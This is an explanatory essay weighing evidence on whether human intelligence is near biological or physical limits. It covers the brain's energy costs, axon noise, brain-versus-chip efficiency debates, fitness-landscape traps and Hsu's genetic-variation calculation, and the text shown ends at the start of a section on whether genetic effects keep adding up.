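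Children's brains take a much larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined scans of glucose use with scans of brain volume. They estimated that the brain takes 53 per cent of resting energy in newborn boys and 60 per cent in newborn girls. The share peaks at about 66 per cent at the age of four. At that age the brain uses over 40 per cent of all the energy a child needs, including energy for play. Older estimates had put the peak at birth.

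Children also grow most slowly at about that age. Weight gain slows as the brain's energy use rises, and speeds up as it falls. Kuzawa and colleagues infer that the body cannot grow quickly while the brain is using so much energy. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) adds that synapses, the connections between neurons, are most numerous at this age. The match in timing is good evidence for a trade-off, but slow growth might also have evolved for another reason, such as giving children longer to learn.

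### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

Large-brained mammals, including humans, do not consistently use more energy at rest than other mammals of their size. In *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, Aiello and Wheeler (1995) reasoned that another organ must therefore use less, and proposed the gut. The liver and gut use as much energy for their weight as the brain does, but of the organs with such high energy use, only the gut is markedly small in humans. A small gut is enough only if an animal's food is easy to digest, so on this hypothesis a better diet made the larger brain possible.

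Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, found no evidence of this trade-off across 100 mammal species. Species with large brains for their size did not tend to have a smaller gut, or a smaller version of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They did tend to have less body fat. Stored fat helps an animal survive a food shortage, and a large brain can help it find food that others miss, so a species may need only one of them. Humans have plenty of both. The researchers suggest that this is because extra fat is less of a burden to an animal that walks on two legs than to one that climbs.

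However, the sample included no humans. Jack Baker, an anthropological researcher, objected in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that the original hypothesis was specifically about human origins. In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik (2014) reject the hypothesis as a general rule but accept that it may still explain the difference between humans and great apes.

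Experiments with fish show that the trade-off can happen. Guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, and the females had fewer young. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, found that these fish were no keener to feed and no better at digesting food.

Evidence from living people is inconclusive. In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (2024), Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues measured the brains, muscles and several organs of 70 young women. Their estimates suggested that greater investment in the brain goes with less muscle and smaller organs, but were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect or the opposite effect. They could not measure the gut because it moves too much during a scan.

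Animals can also support a larger brain by taking in more energy. Isler and van Schaik report that differences in resting energy use explain up to 35 per cent of the variation in relative brain size among primates. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors got more energy by cooking. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, she points out that great apes may have to forage for eight hours a day, and that cooking lets people get far more energy from the same food. But *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* calculates that early humans could have supported a large brain by foraging for raw food for five to six hours a day, whereas an earlier study had estimated more than nine.

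Researchers therefore disagree about how our ancestors fed their brains, but all of these explanations concern how to manage on limited food. Someone who can eat more does not need a smaller gut or slower growth to fuel the brain.

### Feeding a brain ten per cent larger

A brain ten per cent larger than today's average would have a volume of about 1,460 millilitres, roughly what DeSilva and colleagues found for Ice Age skulls. If it also had ten per cent more neurons, it would need about 52 more kilocalories a day, or half a banana. The United Nations food agency's *Food balance sheets 2010–2022* (FAO, 2024) puts the world's food supply at 2,985 kilocalories per person per day in 2022, so the extra energy is 1.7 per cent of the supply. Some of that food is wasted and many people get much less than the average, but even for someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, the increase is 2.6 per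 cent. For a four-year-old, a brain that used ten per cent more energy would raise total needs by about 4 per cent.

The same half a banana could have mattered a great deal to our ancestors. If food limited how many children a family could raise, people who needed 2 per cent more food might have had 2 per cent fewer surviving children. An allele that enlarged the brain by 10 per cent, and so raised food needs by 2 per cent, would then have a selection coefficient of −0.02 before counting any benefit. The size of that effect is 400 times the drift barrier in a population of 10,000. The allele could spread through selection only if the benefits of a larger brain raised fitness by more than 2 per cent.

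Lean seasons would have made a large brain's energy needs harder to meet. The brain uses almost as much energy when idle as when working, and the body cannot temporarily cut that supply without risking permanent damage. People with larger brains could have found enough food in most months and still starved in the worst one. This is a plausible reason why brains stopped getting bigger.

### Longer and thicker connections

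Larger brains also have to send signals over longer distances, a problem that more food would not solve. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. Signals take longer to travel along longer axons unless the axons are also thicker, because thicker axons carry signals faster.

Thickening axons takes a lot of space and energy. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. If a brain became twice as long, wide and high, its signals would have to travel twice as far. To arrive in the same time, they would have to go twice as fast, which would require axons four times as thick. These axons would also be twice as long, so each would take up 32 times as much space, but the brain would have only eight times the volume. In practice, axons in larger brains thicken by less than this, and signals arrive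 later.

Larger brains are also harder to keep well connected. Doubling the number of neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000, so linking every pair directly would take about four times as many connections. No real brain comes near that, and large brains directly connect a smaller share of pairs than small ones do. They group neurons into areas with many connections within each area and few between areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this is why large brains have so many specialised areas, which researchers used to regard as a sign of intelligence.

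These problems are small for a modest increase in brain size. A human brain with ten per cent more volume would be only about 3 per cent wider. Signals would take 3 per cent longer to cross it, or the same time if its axons were about 7 per cent thicker. Wiring problems make it doubtful that a brain the size of a beach ball would work well, but they are weak evidence that ours is already as large as it can usefully be.

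### Why elephants and whales do not outthink us

In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so a bigger brain has fewer neurons for its size. Primates largely avoid this. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons, but a rodent brain that doubles in mass gains only 60 per cent more neurons. A brain that scaled like a rodent's and had 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, would weigh 45 kilograms.

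Elephants have about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as we do. But 97 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and only about 6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning. Humans have about 16 billion there. Elephant neurons are also about six times as large as ours, so their signals have to travel further.

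Whales are harder to explain, because long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans, according to the blog post *Brain Efficiency*. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks that intelligence across species depends on both the number of cortical neurons and how quickly they communicate. Whale neurons are large and widely spaced, which may slow communication enough to explain why whales don't seem more intelligent than humans, though nobody has a fair test to compare the two. Pilot whales are still evidence that mammal genomes can produce a cortex with many more neurons than a human's.

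### Why neurons cannot keep shrinking

Smaller neurons would pack more closely and have shorter axons, which could make a brain faster, but noise limits how small they can be. Neurons produce electrical signals by opening and closing ion channels, protein valves that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. The channels are so small that heat alone can flip them open or shut. A neuron gets a reliable signal only by using many channels at once, so that their errors mostly average out.

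With fewer channels, the errors average out less well. If each of 10,000 channels has an even chance of being open, about 5,000 will be open at any time, typically give or take 50, or 1 per cent. With 100 channels, about 50 will be open, typically give or take 5, or 10 per cent. Stiffer channels would flip by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to operate them.

Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated how thin an axon can be before false signals become unmanageable. In an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false signals a second, and would send more than 100 if they were only slightly thinner. Laughlin concludes that the axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit of thinness.

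Brains cannot save much energy by leaving out long connections either. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and colleagues estimated how quickly signals passed between brain areas in 29 healthy people, and found that those with the fastest and most direct communication had the best working memory. A 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi linked shorter paths between areas with higher IQ. Bullmore concludes that intelligence requires some long-distance wiring, even though it uses a lot of energy. Both studies found only correlations, and Bullmore's sample was small, but their results agree.

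Together these results are good evidence that the brain's parts are near their limits. Axons can't be much thinner, and a much larger brain would be slower or would need far more wiring. The evidence that intelligence is near its limit is much weaker, because the same noise affects everyone's axons, including John von Neumann's, and people still differ greatly in intelligence. Brain volume accounts for little of this difference, so much of it probably depends on how the neurons are connected and how well they work together. We can't infer from a limit on axon thickness how much better that organisation could get.

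Roth also argues that when separate lineages arrive at the same design, there may be little room left to improve it. Although the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. But honeybees and humans share this arrangement and differ greatly in intelligence, so having it cannot mean that a species is near the limit of intelligence. Laughlin himself doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He told Scientific American that he instead expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain.

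### Neurons and electronics

Machines do not have to be made of cells, and electronic parts are far faster than neurons. The figures here come from *Brain Efficiency*.

| | Neurons | Electronic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of operation | about 1,000 signals a second | about 1 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | up to 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second |

Natural selection could not have closed this gap by giving animals silicon chips. Manufacturers make chips from highly purified silicon in furnaces at around 1,000 degrees Celsius, a temperature that would destroy any cell.

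The brain partly makes up for the slowness of its neurons by using huge numbers of them at the same time. People can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and each step of processing in the brain takes about a hundredth of a second, so the task needs only around ten steps. A simple computer that handles one instruction at a time would need vastly more steps, so a chip that switches a million times as fast as a neuron would not let it think a million times as fast as a person.

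The difference in speed would matter most for a machine that worked like a brain. An artificial copy of a person's brain running at 1,000 times the normal speed could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that such a machine would need about 10 kilowatts, roughly what four electric kettles use. An animal with a brain like that would have to eat as much as nearly 70 people, and it would have no way to get rid of the heat. Many machines already use more power than that, so the physical ceiling is far above the biological one even if no one ever improves on the brain's design.

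### Is the brain close to the limits of energy efficiency?

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, also argues that large brains level off at similar numbers of neurons. But he thinks the brain is close to a different physical limit, and claims that no conventional computer could do the same amount of computing with much less energy.

His starting point is the *Landauer limit*. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny unit of energy. Cannell argues that a practical computer needs far more than this minimum, for three reasons:

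- A bit that uses so little energy is unreliable, because heat often flips it. A reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt.
- A wire behaves like a chain of segments about a nanometre long, and each segment uses energy to pass a bit to the next. For all the brain's wiring, that adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- A synapse does something like multiplying two numbers. It represents them by amounts of electric charge, and needs about 100,000 charged particles to be precise enough. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

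Cannell takes the brain's actual power use to be about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum. (Herculano-Houzel's 516 kilocalories a day is equivalent to 25 watts.)

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A computer can use a lot of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. A machine also does not have to multiply the way a synapse does. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 electronvolts to multiply two eight-bit numbers, but under the Landauer limit a digital method could take less than 0.32 electronvolts.

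Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Machines that recover the energy may never be practical. This reasonably defends a claim about the computers people are likely to build soon, but Cannell has given up the claim about what physics allows.

Critics also disputed Cannell's account of wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a public debate with prizes for the best technical arguments. One contributor calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable with a 1-watt input signal could carry 160 billion bits a second and would lose 0.906 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, explained why the bound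 fails. The voltage along a short wire rises and falls almost everywhere at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from one segment to the next. The organiser had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and became much more sceptical, although he still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

Even if Cannell were right about energy, the brain would not be close to the physical ceiling on intelligence. Efficiency measures how much computing a system does per unit of energy, so a less efficient system can do more in total if it has more energy. A bicycle uses far less energy than a train, but the train is faster. We would expect selection to produce an efficient brain when food was scarce, but a machine connected to a power station does not need to be so efficient.

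### Tasks at which machines are better

Machines have been better than the best people at some tasks for years. Arithmetic is the oldest case, and Cannell accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. In a standard image recognition test, trained people correctly name the subject of a photograph within five guesses up to 95 per cent of the time, but by 2021 the best AI systems managed about 99 per cent. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo reached the level of human champions after about 400,000 games, ten times as many as a professional plays in a decade of training. Its successor, AlphaZero, needed about 40,000. Both went on to surpass every human player.

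Machines have outperformed humans at each of these tasks, so human performance is below the physical ceiling. None of these machines is made of nerve cells, so the biological ceiling could still be anywhere above the best human performance so far. It is probably furthest below the physical ceiling for tasks that require a long series of simple steps, such as multiplying large numbers, because no genome can make a neuron that switches as fast as a chip. The two ceilings could be much closer together for tasks that billions of neurons can work on at the same time, such as recognising a face.

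## Improvement one small step at a time

Neurons can't switch as fast as chips, but a brain with ordinary neurons arranged differently might still think much better than ours. Natural selection could have produced such a brain only through a series of small changes that were each useful at the time.

### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb through hilly country. Each place in this *fitness landscape* is a possible genome, its height is that genome's fitness, and neighbouring genomes differ at a single site. Mutations take a population to neighbouring places, and selection keeps the moves that lead uphill. The climb ends at a *local optimum*, where every neighbour is lower, even if a higher peak lies across a valley.

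Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. It plays a small part in immunity but is easily infected, and appendicitis was life-threatening before surgery, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. But they say a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. If so, each small reduction in its size lowered fitness, and only a mutation that removed the whole organ at once could have avoided this. The explanation is plausible, but it fails if the appendix is more useful than they suppose.

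Valleys exist because of *epistasis*, meaning that an allele's effect depends on which other alleles are present. If the effects of alleles on fitness added up, each site would have one best version whatever the rest of the genome contained, and every path to the top would lead uphill all the way. According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains two mutations that are each harmful alone but beneficial when the other is already present. Such a pair does not guarantee a second peak, because a third mutation may open an uphill path around the valley.

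In 2006 researchers mapped a small landscape in full, using five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at protecting the bacterium from an antibiotic. They built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance each one gave. Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Selection could still reach the best enzyme, although most routes to it included a step that lowered resistance.

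Height in these landscapes represents fitness, so people on a higher peak might not be more intelligent than we are. They might instead resist disease better. Valleys could have kept evolution from reaching greater intelligence only if some of the genomes beyond them build better brains.

### Waiting for two mutations

Suppose that two mutations each lower fitness by 1 per cent alone but raise it by 5 per cent together. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of each site. Let each mutation arise in one copy in 100 million per generation, which is about right if any change to one particular DNA letter will do. A success then takes three events:

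1. The first mutation arises. This happens 20,000 ÷ 100 million = 0.0002 times per generation, or once every 5,000 generations.
2. The second mutation arises in a descendant of the first. Each copy of the first leaves 0.99 copies on average, so the expected total over all generations is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 copies. Each has a one in 100 million chance of acquiring the second mutation, which makes one in a million altogether.
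3. The pair survives its first few generations. As for any new mutation with an advantage *s*, the chance is about 2*s*, here 10 per cent.

Multiplying these gives one success in fifty billion generations. If *N* is the number of people, *μ* the mutation rate, *δ* the loss from one mutation and *s* the gain from both, then

rate = 2*N* × *μ*² × 2*s*/*δ*.

At 25 years per generation, the wait is about 90 times the age of the universe. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) derives the same formula for organisms that reproduce without sex, except that its model gives the pair a survival chance of *s* instead of 2*s*. The wait would fall to about 100 million generations if the first mutation were harmless, because it could then spread to everyone by chance.

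The calculation assumes that the mutations arise in one particular order, and allowing either order halves the wait. It also assumes a steady population, large enough that the first mutation never becomes common by chance. The most important assumption is that the two sites are close together on the same chromosome. A person with both mutations has 2.1 children if the average is two. If the sites are neighbours, half of the children inherit the pair, which makes 1.05 carriers, and the pair spreads. If the sites are on different chromosomes, the pair is often broken up and only a quarter of the children inherit both, which makes about 0.53 carriers, too few for the pair to spread.

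*The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) shows how much this matters. When sites are far apart, selection starts to favour the mutations only after both have become fairly common, here about one copy in seven. Until then selection works against them, so they can become that common only through extraordinary luck. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives a wait of roughly 10²³ generations, trillions of times longer than for neighbouring sites.

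This estimate is for one particular pair of letters, but there are many other pairs. The human genome has about three billion letters, and roughly 1.5 million billion pairs lie within half a million letters of each other, close enough to stay together in most families for many generations. If one such pair in ten million worked like the one in the example, some pair would succeed about every 170 generations. If only one in a trillion did, the wait would be 17 million generations. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the estimate of fifty billion generations implies that selection will miss almost any improvement we name in advance, but not that it will miss them all.

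*Waiting for two mutations* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2008) studied a realistic case in which one mutation damages a short stretch of DNA that helps to control a gene and another creates a replacement nearby. It calculated that this pair of changes takes a few million years in fruit flies but more than 100 million in humans, because our effective population is much smaller. The paper also describes how much shorter the wait becomes when any of several sequences will work. Suppose a human gene needs a particular eight-letter sequence somewhere in a region of 1,000 letters. If no seven-letter match already exists, an exact match takes about 650 million years to appear. If any seven of the eight letters are enough, the average wait is about 60,000 years.

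### How rugged is the landscape?

The *NK model*, which Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s, shows how interactions between sites affect the whole climb. A genome in the model has *N* sites (*N* is not the population size here). Each site contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own letter and on the letters at *K* other sites, and the modeller draws these amounts at random. When *K* is zero, there is no epistasis. When *K* is *N* − 1, every site interacts with every other, so changing one letter gives the genome a new random fitness.

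Peck and Waxman compare the two extremes of epistasis for a genome of *L* sites. Without epistasis, a population that starts at a random genome always reaches the best one, after changing about three-quarters of its letters. With maximal epistasis, it stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) improvements. For a bacterium with five million sites, that is roughly 17 improvements, which change only about one letter in 300,000.

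The climb is so short because further improvements quickly run out. Each genome has 3*L* neighbours, or 15 million here, since every letter can change into three others. Each improvement moves the population to a randomly chosen better neighbour, which typically cuts the share of genomes that are better still by a factor of about 2.7. After 16 or 17 such cuts, the expected number of better neighbours among the 15 million falls below one.

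A population that stops at a typical peak in this landscape is fitter than all but about one in 15 million genomes. But there are 4⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible genomes, so the number of fitter ones has more than three million digits. An evolved design can therefore be far better than almost any random design and still be far below the best.

Real landscapes are less extreme. Srivastava and colleagues report that the small landscapes measured so far mostly fall between the additive and random cases. The alleles that differ between living people also seem to have mostly additive effects on intelligence. This is some evidence that the landscape is smooth near present-day human genomes, but we can infer little from those alleles about brains that nobody has ever had.

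Additive effects on intelligence also don't imply additive effects on fitness. Suppose that people with an IQ of 100 leave the most descendants and that two alleles each add five points. Either allele helps a population with an average IQ of 95, but adding the second then does harm because it raises the average to 105. The fitness landscape can therefore have several peaks, with different alleles at each but an average IQ near 100 at all of them. These peaks exist because fitness is highest at an IQ of 100, so crossing a valley from one to another would not make the population much more intelligent.

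### A climb that takes too long

Even a landscape with a single peak can defeat selection, because the path to the top may be too long. Consider three sites that can each be 0 or 1, and suppose that fitness rises along this sequence of genomes:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

Each step improves the genome by changing one site, but the population takes seven steps to reach a genome that differs from the first at only one site. It could have got there in one step if the right mutation had happened to arise first. With 60 sites, the same pattern takes more than a billion billion steps.

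*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), by the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev, proves that in some NK landscapes, even with *K* = 2, every uphill path from certain genomes is exponentially long. Other landscapes have only one peak and always a short path to it, but a population that takes useful mutations as they arise will usually miss the short path and take an enormous number of steps instead.

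In 2019, as a doctoral student at Oxford, Kaznatcheev extended this to populations that always take the largest improvement available. One of his landscapes has a single peak and only 120 sites. Srivastava and colleagues report that a population taking one step per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a mountain that has become a maze.

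If the brain's landscape were like this, intelligence could keep rising slowly for as long as humans existed without approaching the biological ceiling. But Kaznatcheev built these landscapes to be hard. Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying the result to nature, because nobody knows whether real landscapes have this structure and the models leave out much of what happens in real populations. The proof shows that a landscape without valleys does not guarantee that evolution will reach the best design, but it gives no reason to think that human brains are on such a path.

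### Three other traps

*Pleiotropy*, the influence of one gene on several traits, can keep a harmful effect in a population because it comes with a useful one. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the ε4 allele of the gene *APOE*, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect mental development. They say that mutations in other genes usually cancel such harm eventually and leave the benefits, but this can take a long time. Some alleles that improve thinking may be rare because they also cause harm that no other mutation has yet cancelled.

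A second trap comes from the way people inherit genes. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none lose 10 per cent to malaria, and people with two lose 90 per cent. Selection then holds the allele at a frequency of 10 per cent:

| Copies of the allele | Share of births | Fitness |
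|---|---|---|
| None | 81 per cent | 0.9 |
| One | 18 per cent | 1.0 |
| Two | 1 per cent | 0.1 |

The average fitness is 0.91, hardly better than the 0.90 of a population without the allele. If everyone had exactly one copy, the average would be 1, but selection cannot keep a population in that state, because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Parents who used genetic screening could avoid both outcomes. If any alleles improve the brain only in single copies, most people would lack the best combination for the same reason, even though the genome for it already exists.

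Evolution can also get stuck in an arms race, where the best design for each individual depends on what the others do. Peahens prefer males with extravagant tails, which only healthy males can grow. The species would probably do better with a less burdensome signal of health, but a peacock with a modest tail would find no mate, and a peahen who chose him would have sons who attracted few mates. Competition between people could have pushed intelligence up in the same way, or directed it into showing off and outwitting rivals at the expense of other kinds of thinking. The mix of abilities that evolves in an arms race is therefore a poor guide to the best mix for everyone, but an arms race does not by itself hold down the overall level of intelligence.

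### Ways round a valley

Wright's picture of hills can mislead because it has only two horizontal dimensions, while a genome has millions. A population facing a valley may have a ridge to one side. Researchers who measured large landscapes for two bacterial proteins, the enzyme DHFR and the gene regulator TetR, found many peaks but also uphill routes to the high ones from many starting points. Even in the completely random landscape, about 53 per cent of all genomes have an uphill path to an average peak when each site has four possible letters.

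A path helps only if the population takes it, and Srivastava and colleagues stress that many populations do not. In one set of model landscapes, allowing more versions of each site created more paths to the highest peak but made populations less likely to reach it, because the number of wrong turns grew too. The number of peaks is also a poor guide to whether long uphill routes exist. NK landscapes with few interactions have fewer peaks than random ones, but in long genomes those interactions can block every long uphill route.

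A population with no improvement one step away can also drift among the many genomes that build the same molecule or organ, without gaining or losing fitness, until an improvement comes within reach. Suppose that a set of equivalent genomes borders on 99 other designs, with fitness assigned at random. The chance that none of the 99 is better is only one in 100. But drifting across a large set of equivalent genomes can take so long that the population is effectively trapped there.

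Hidden variation may help sexual populations cross fitness valleys that new mutations could never cross. Some mutations do almost nothing under normal conditions but have strong effects when the environment changes. Selection hardly acts on them before the change, so they can become fairly common, and the change then exposes many combinations at once. Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, simulated valleys up to four mutations wide. Wider valleys were harder to cross, but the number of possible combinations grew so fast with width that adaptations needing several mutations often outnumbered those needing one. They estimate that a population like that of fruit flies has about 100 million available combinations of four mutations.

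Their result depends on how many mutations affect a trait in the whole population in each generation. They estimate about 10 for a fruit-fly trait that involves ten genes. With the same mutation rate per gene and an effective population of 10,000, a ten-gene human trait would have only 0.1, but one that involved 1,000 genes would have 10. Intelligence involves a very large number of genes, so the mechanism could well have worked on it. The weak point is the assumption that a combination of four mutations is not vastly less likely to be useful than a single mutation. Trotter and colleagues admit that their conclusion could fail if such combinations are vastly less likely to be useful, which may be true for an organ as intricate as the brain.

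Wright thought that small, partly separate groups could cross valleys by chance. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) confirms that dividing a population can speed up the crossing, at least in organisms that reproduce asexually. In an isolated band of 50 people, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent is about a third as likely to spread to everyone as a neutral one, while in a population of 10,000 it has almost no chance. But in a band of 50, it would then take about 10 million generations for one particular second mutation to arise and last. No human band stayed isolated for nearly that long, so small groups probably helped only when both alleles were already present.

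Changing conditions can turn a peak into a slope, as easier access to food may have done for brain size. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which such changes helped sexual populations escape local peaks. Our ancestors lived through ice ages, new diets and the start of farming, so they probably didn't spend hundreds of thousands of years at one unchanging peak.

The history of the brain is the strongest evidence against a serious trap. The brain more than tripled in volume, and at every stage people with the brains of the time survived and had children, so there must have been a series of viable steps from an ape's brain to ours. But we cannot tell from fossils how many better designs our ancestors missed because the first step towards each was harmful, and a long series of improvements can still end at a local optimum.

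### Making several changes at once

A planner does not need every step to be an improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that an engineer can start with a goal and work backwards to the genetic changes it requires. Someone who knew about the pair of mutations in the earlier example could introduce both in one embryo, instead of waiting fifty billion generations. The researchers who studied the bacterial enzyme could build the best version directly, even though most orders of adding its mutations one at a time included a step that made the enzyme worse.

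They knew which five mutations to combine, but nobody has such a list for the brain. A set of 1,000 sites contains about 500,000 possible pairs and 8 trillion possible sets of five. A planner could not search these by trial and error, because each trial would be a child whose adult intelligence could not be measured for some twenty years. Being able to make several mutations at once would therefore help little unless the planner could predict their combined effect.

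Making many changes at once is also dangerous when their effects are unknown. If each of ten untried changes has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, not counting any harm from combining them. Some harm may be hard to notice, as with the engineered mice that learned faster but were more sensitive to pain. Combining alleles that are already common would be much less risky, because millions of people have lived with each of them, though nobody has had them all.

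## How far existing genetic variation could raise intelligence

If selection favoured intelligence for much of the last two million years, it should have removed most alleles that lower intelligence. Yet people still differ a great deal in intelligence, and much of the difference is genetic. A breeder or genetic engineer would have to work with those genetic differences, so how far either could raise intelligence depends partly on why the differences still exist.

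### Why selection has not removed the differences

In 2007, the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller compared three explanations for why genetic differences in intelligence persist. New harmful mutations may arise as fast as selection removes old ones. Selection may favour an allele in some conditions and work against it in others, so that neither version replaces the other. Or selection on each allele may be too weak to remove it. The psychologists thought harmful mutations best explained the differences in intelligence.

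Suppose that 5,000 genes affect the brain, that mutation damages one in 100,000 copies of each gene per generation, and that each damaged copy lowers its carrier's fitness by 0.1 per cent. Damaged copies become more common until selection removes them as fast as they arise, which happens when they make up 0.00001/0.001, or 1 per cent, of all copies. Each person has two copies of each gene, or 10,000 in total, so the average person has about 100 damaged ones, and about two-thirds of people have between 90 and 110. If each damaged copy slightly lowers intelligence, people will continue to differ in intelligence however long selection continues.

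Penke later had doubts, concluding with Jokela in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (2016) that differences in intelligence seem robust against mutations, perhaps because brain development evolved to withstand them.

Whole genomes now provide a better test. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 million variants in 347,630 British people of European ancestry. The variants accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test, compared with 41 per cent in an estimate based on relatives. The true figure for intelligence is probably higher, because people who retake this test often get a different score. Correcting for this inconsistency raises the 33 per cent to about 54 per cent.

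Rare variants, those making up less than 1 per cent of copies, supplied about 43 per cent of the heritability of education, the largest share among the 34 traits studied. Theory predicts that rare variants would supply only about 2 per cent if none of the variants affected fitness and population size were steady. Selection must therefore have kept many of them rare, as the mutation explanation predicts. But selection for an intermediate level of a trait also keeps variants with large effects rare, whether they raise or lower the trait. More than half of the heritability also comes from common variants, which fit the other two explanations better.

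Rare variants may also matter less in adults than in young children. The University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a 2026 study in which the link between rare variants and cognitive ability was strongest at age four and weaker by 16. The link with common variants grew stronger over the same period.

The reason an allele persists affects what we would lose by changing it. Repairing a damaged gene should have few drawbacks. An allele that persists because selection keeps changing direction was harmful in some conditions, and those conditions might return. Alleles under weak selection are harder to judge, because an allele with almost no net effect on fitness may do very little, or it may have a large benefit and a large drawback that cancel out.

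### Hsu's calculation

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that existing alleles could produce someone as far above John von Neumann as von Neumann was above the average person. The calculation is simple. Suppose that intelligence depends on *N* sites, that the helpful and unhelpful alleles are equally common at each, and that every helpful copy adds the same amount. A person has 2*N* copies, and each is as likely to be helpful as a tossed coin is to land heads. The average number of helpful copies is *N*, with a standard deviation of √(2*N* × ½ × ½), or √(*N*/2). The best genome has 2*N* helpful copies, which is *N* more than average. Its distance above the average, in genetic standard deviations, is therefore

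*N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*).

If *N* is 10,000, the average person has 10,000 helpful copies, the standard deviation is 71, and the best genome is 141 standard deviations above the average. With a heritability of 0.5, one genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 IQ points, so the best genome is nominally 1,500 points above the average. Random mating would never produce such a person, because the chance is one in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

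Hsu uses the rougher figure √*N*, or 100 standard deviations, and ignores how common the alleles are. That makes a large difference. If selection has already made most helpful alleles common, most people already have most of the possible benefit:

| Frequency of the helpful alleles | Unhelpful copies in an average person | Best genome, in genetic standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10,000 | 141 |
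| 90 per cent | 2,000 | 47 |
| 99 per cent | 200 | 14 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Hsu assumes that the rarer, mostly unhelpful alleles have frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, which would put the best genome 47 to 71 standard deviations above average. Unequal effects among the sites lower the figure further. The number of sites is also uncertain. Hsu and his colleagues estimated about 10,000 by comparing pairs of people and counting how many more genetic differences they had when their scores were further apart, but the noise in the data was larger than the signal.

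These corrections don't refute the main argument. Even 14 genetic standard deviations would nominally equal 150 IQ points, while Hsu puts von Neumann about 90 points, or six ordinary standard deviations, above average. The greater uncertainty is whether the effects of thousands of alleles would keep adding up.

### Whether the effects keep adding up

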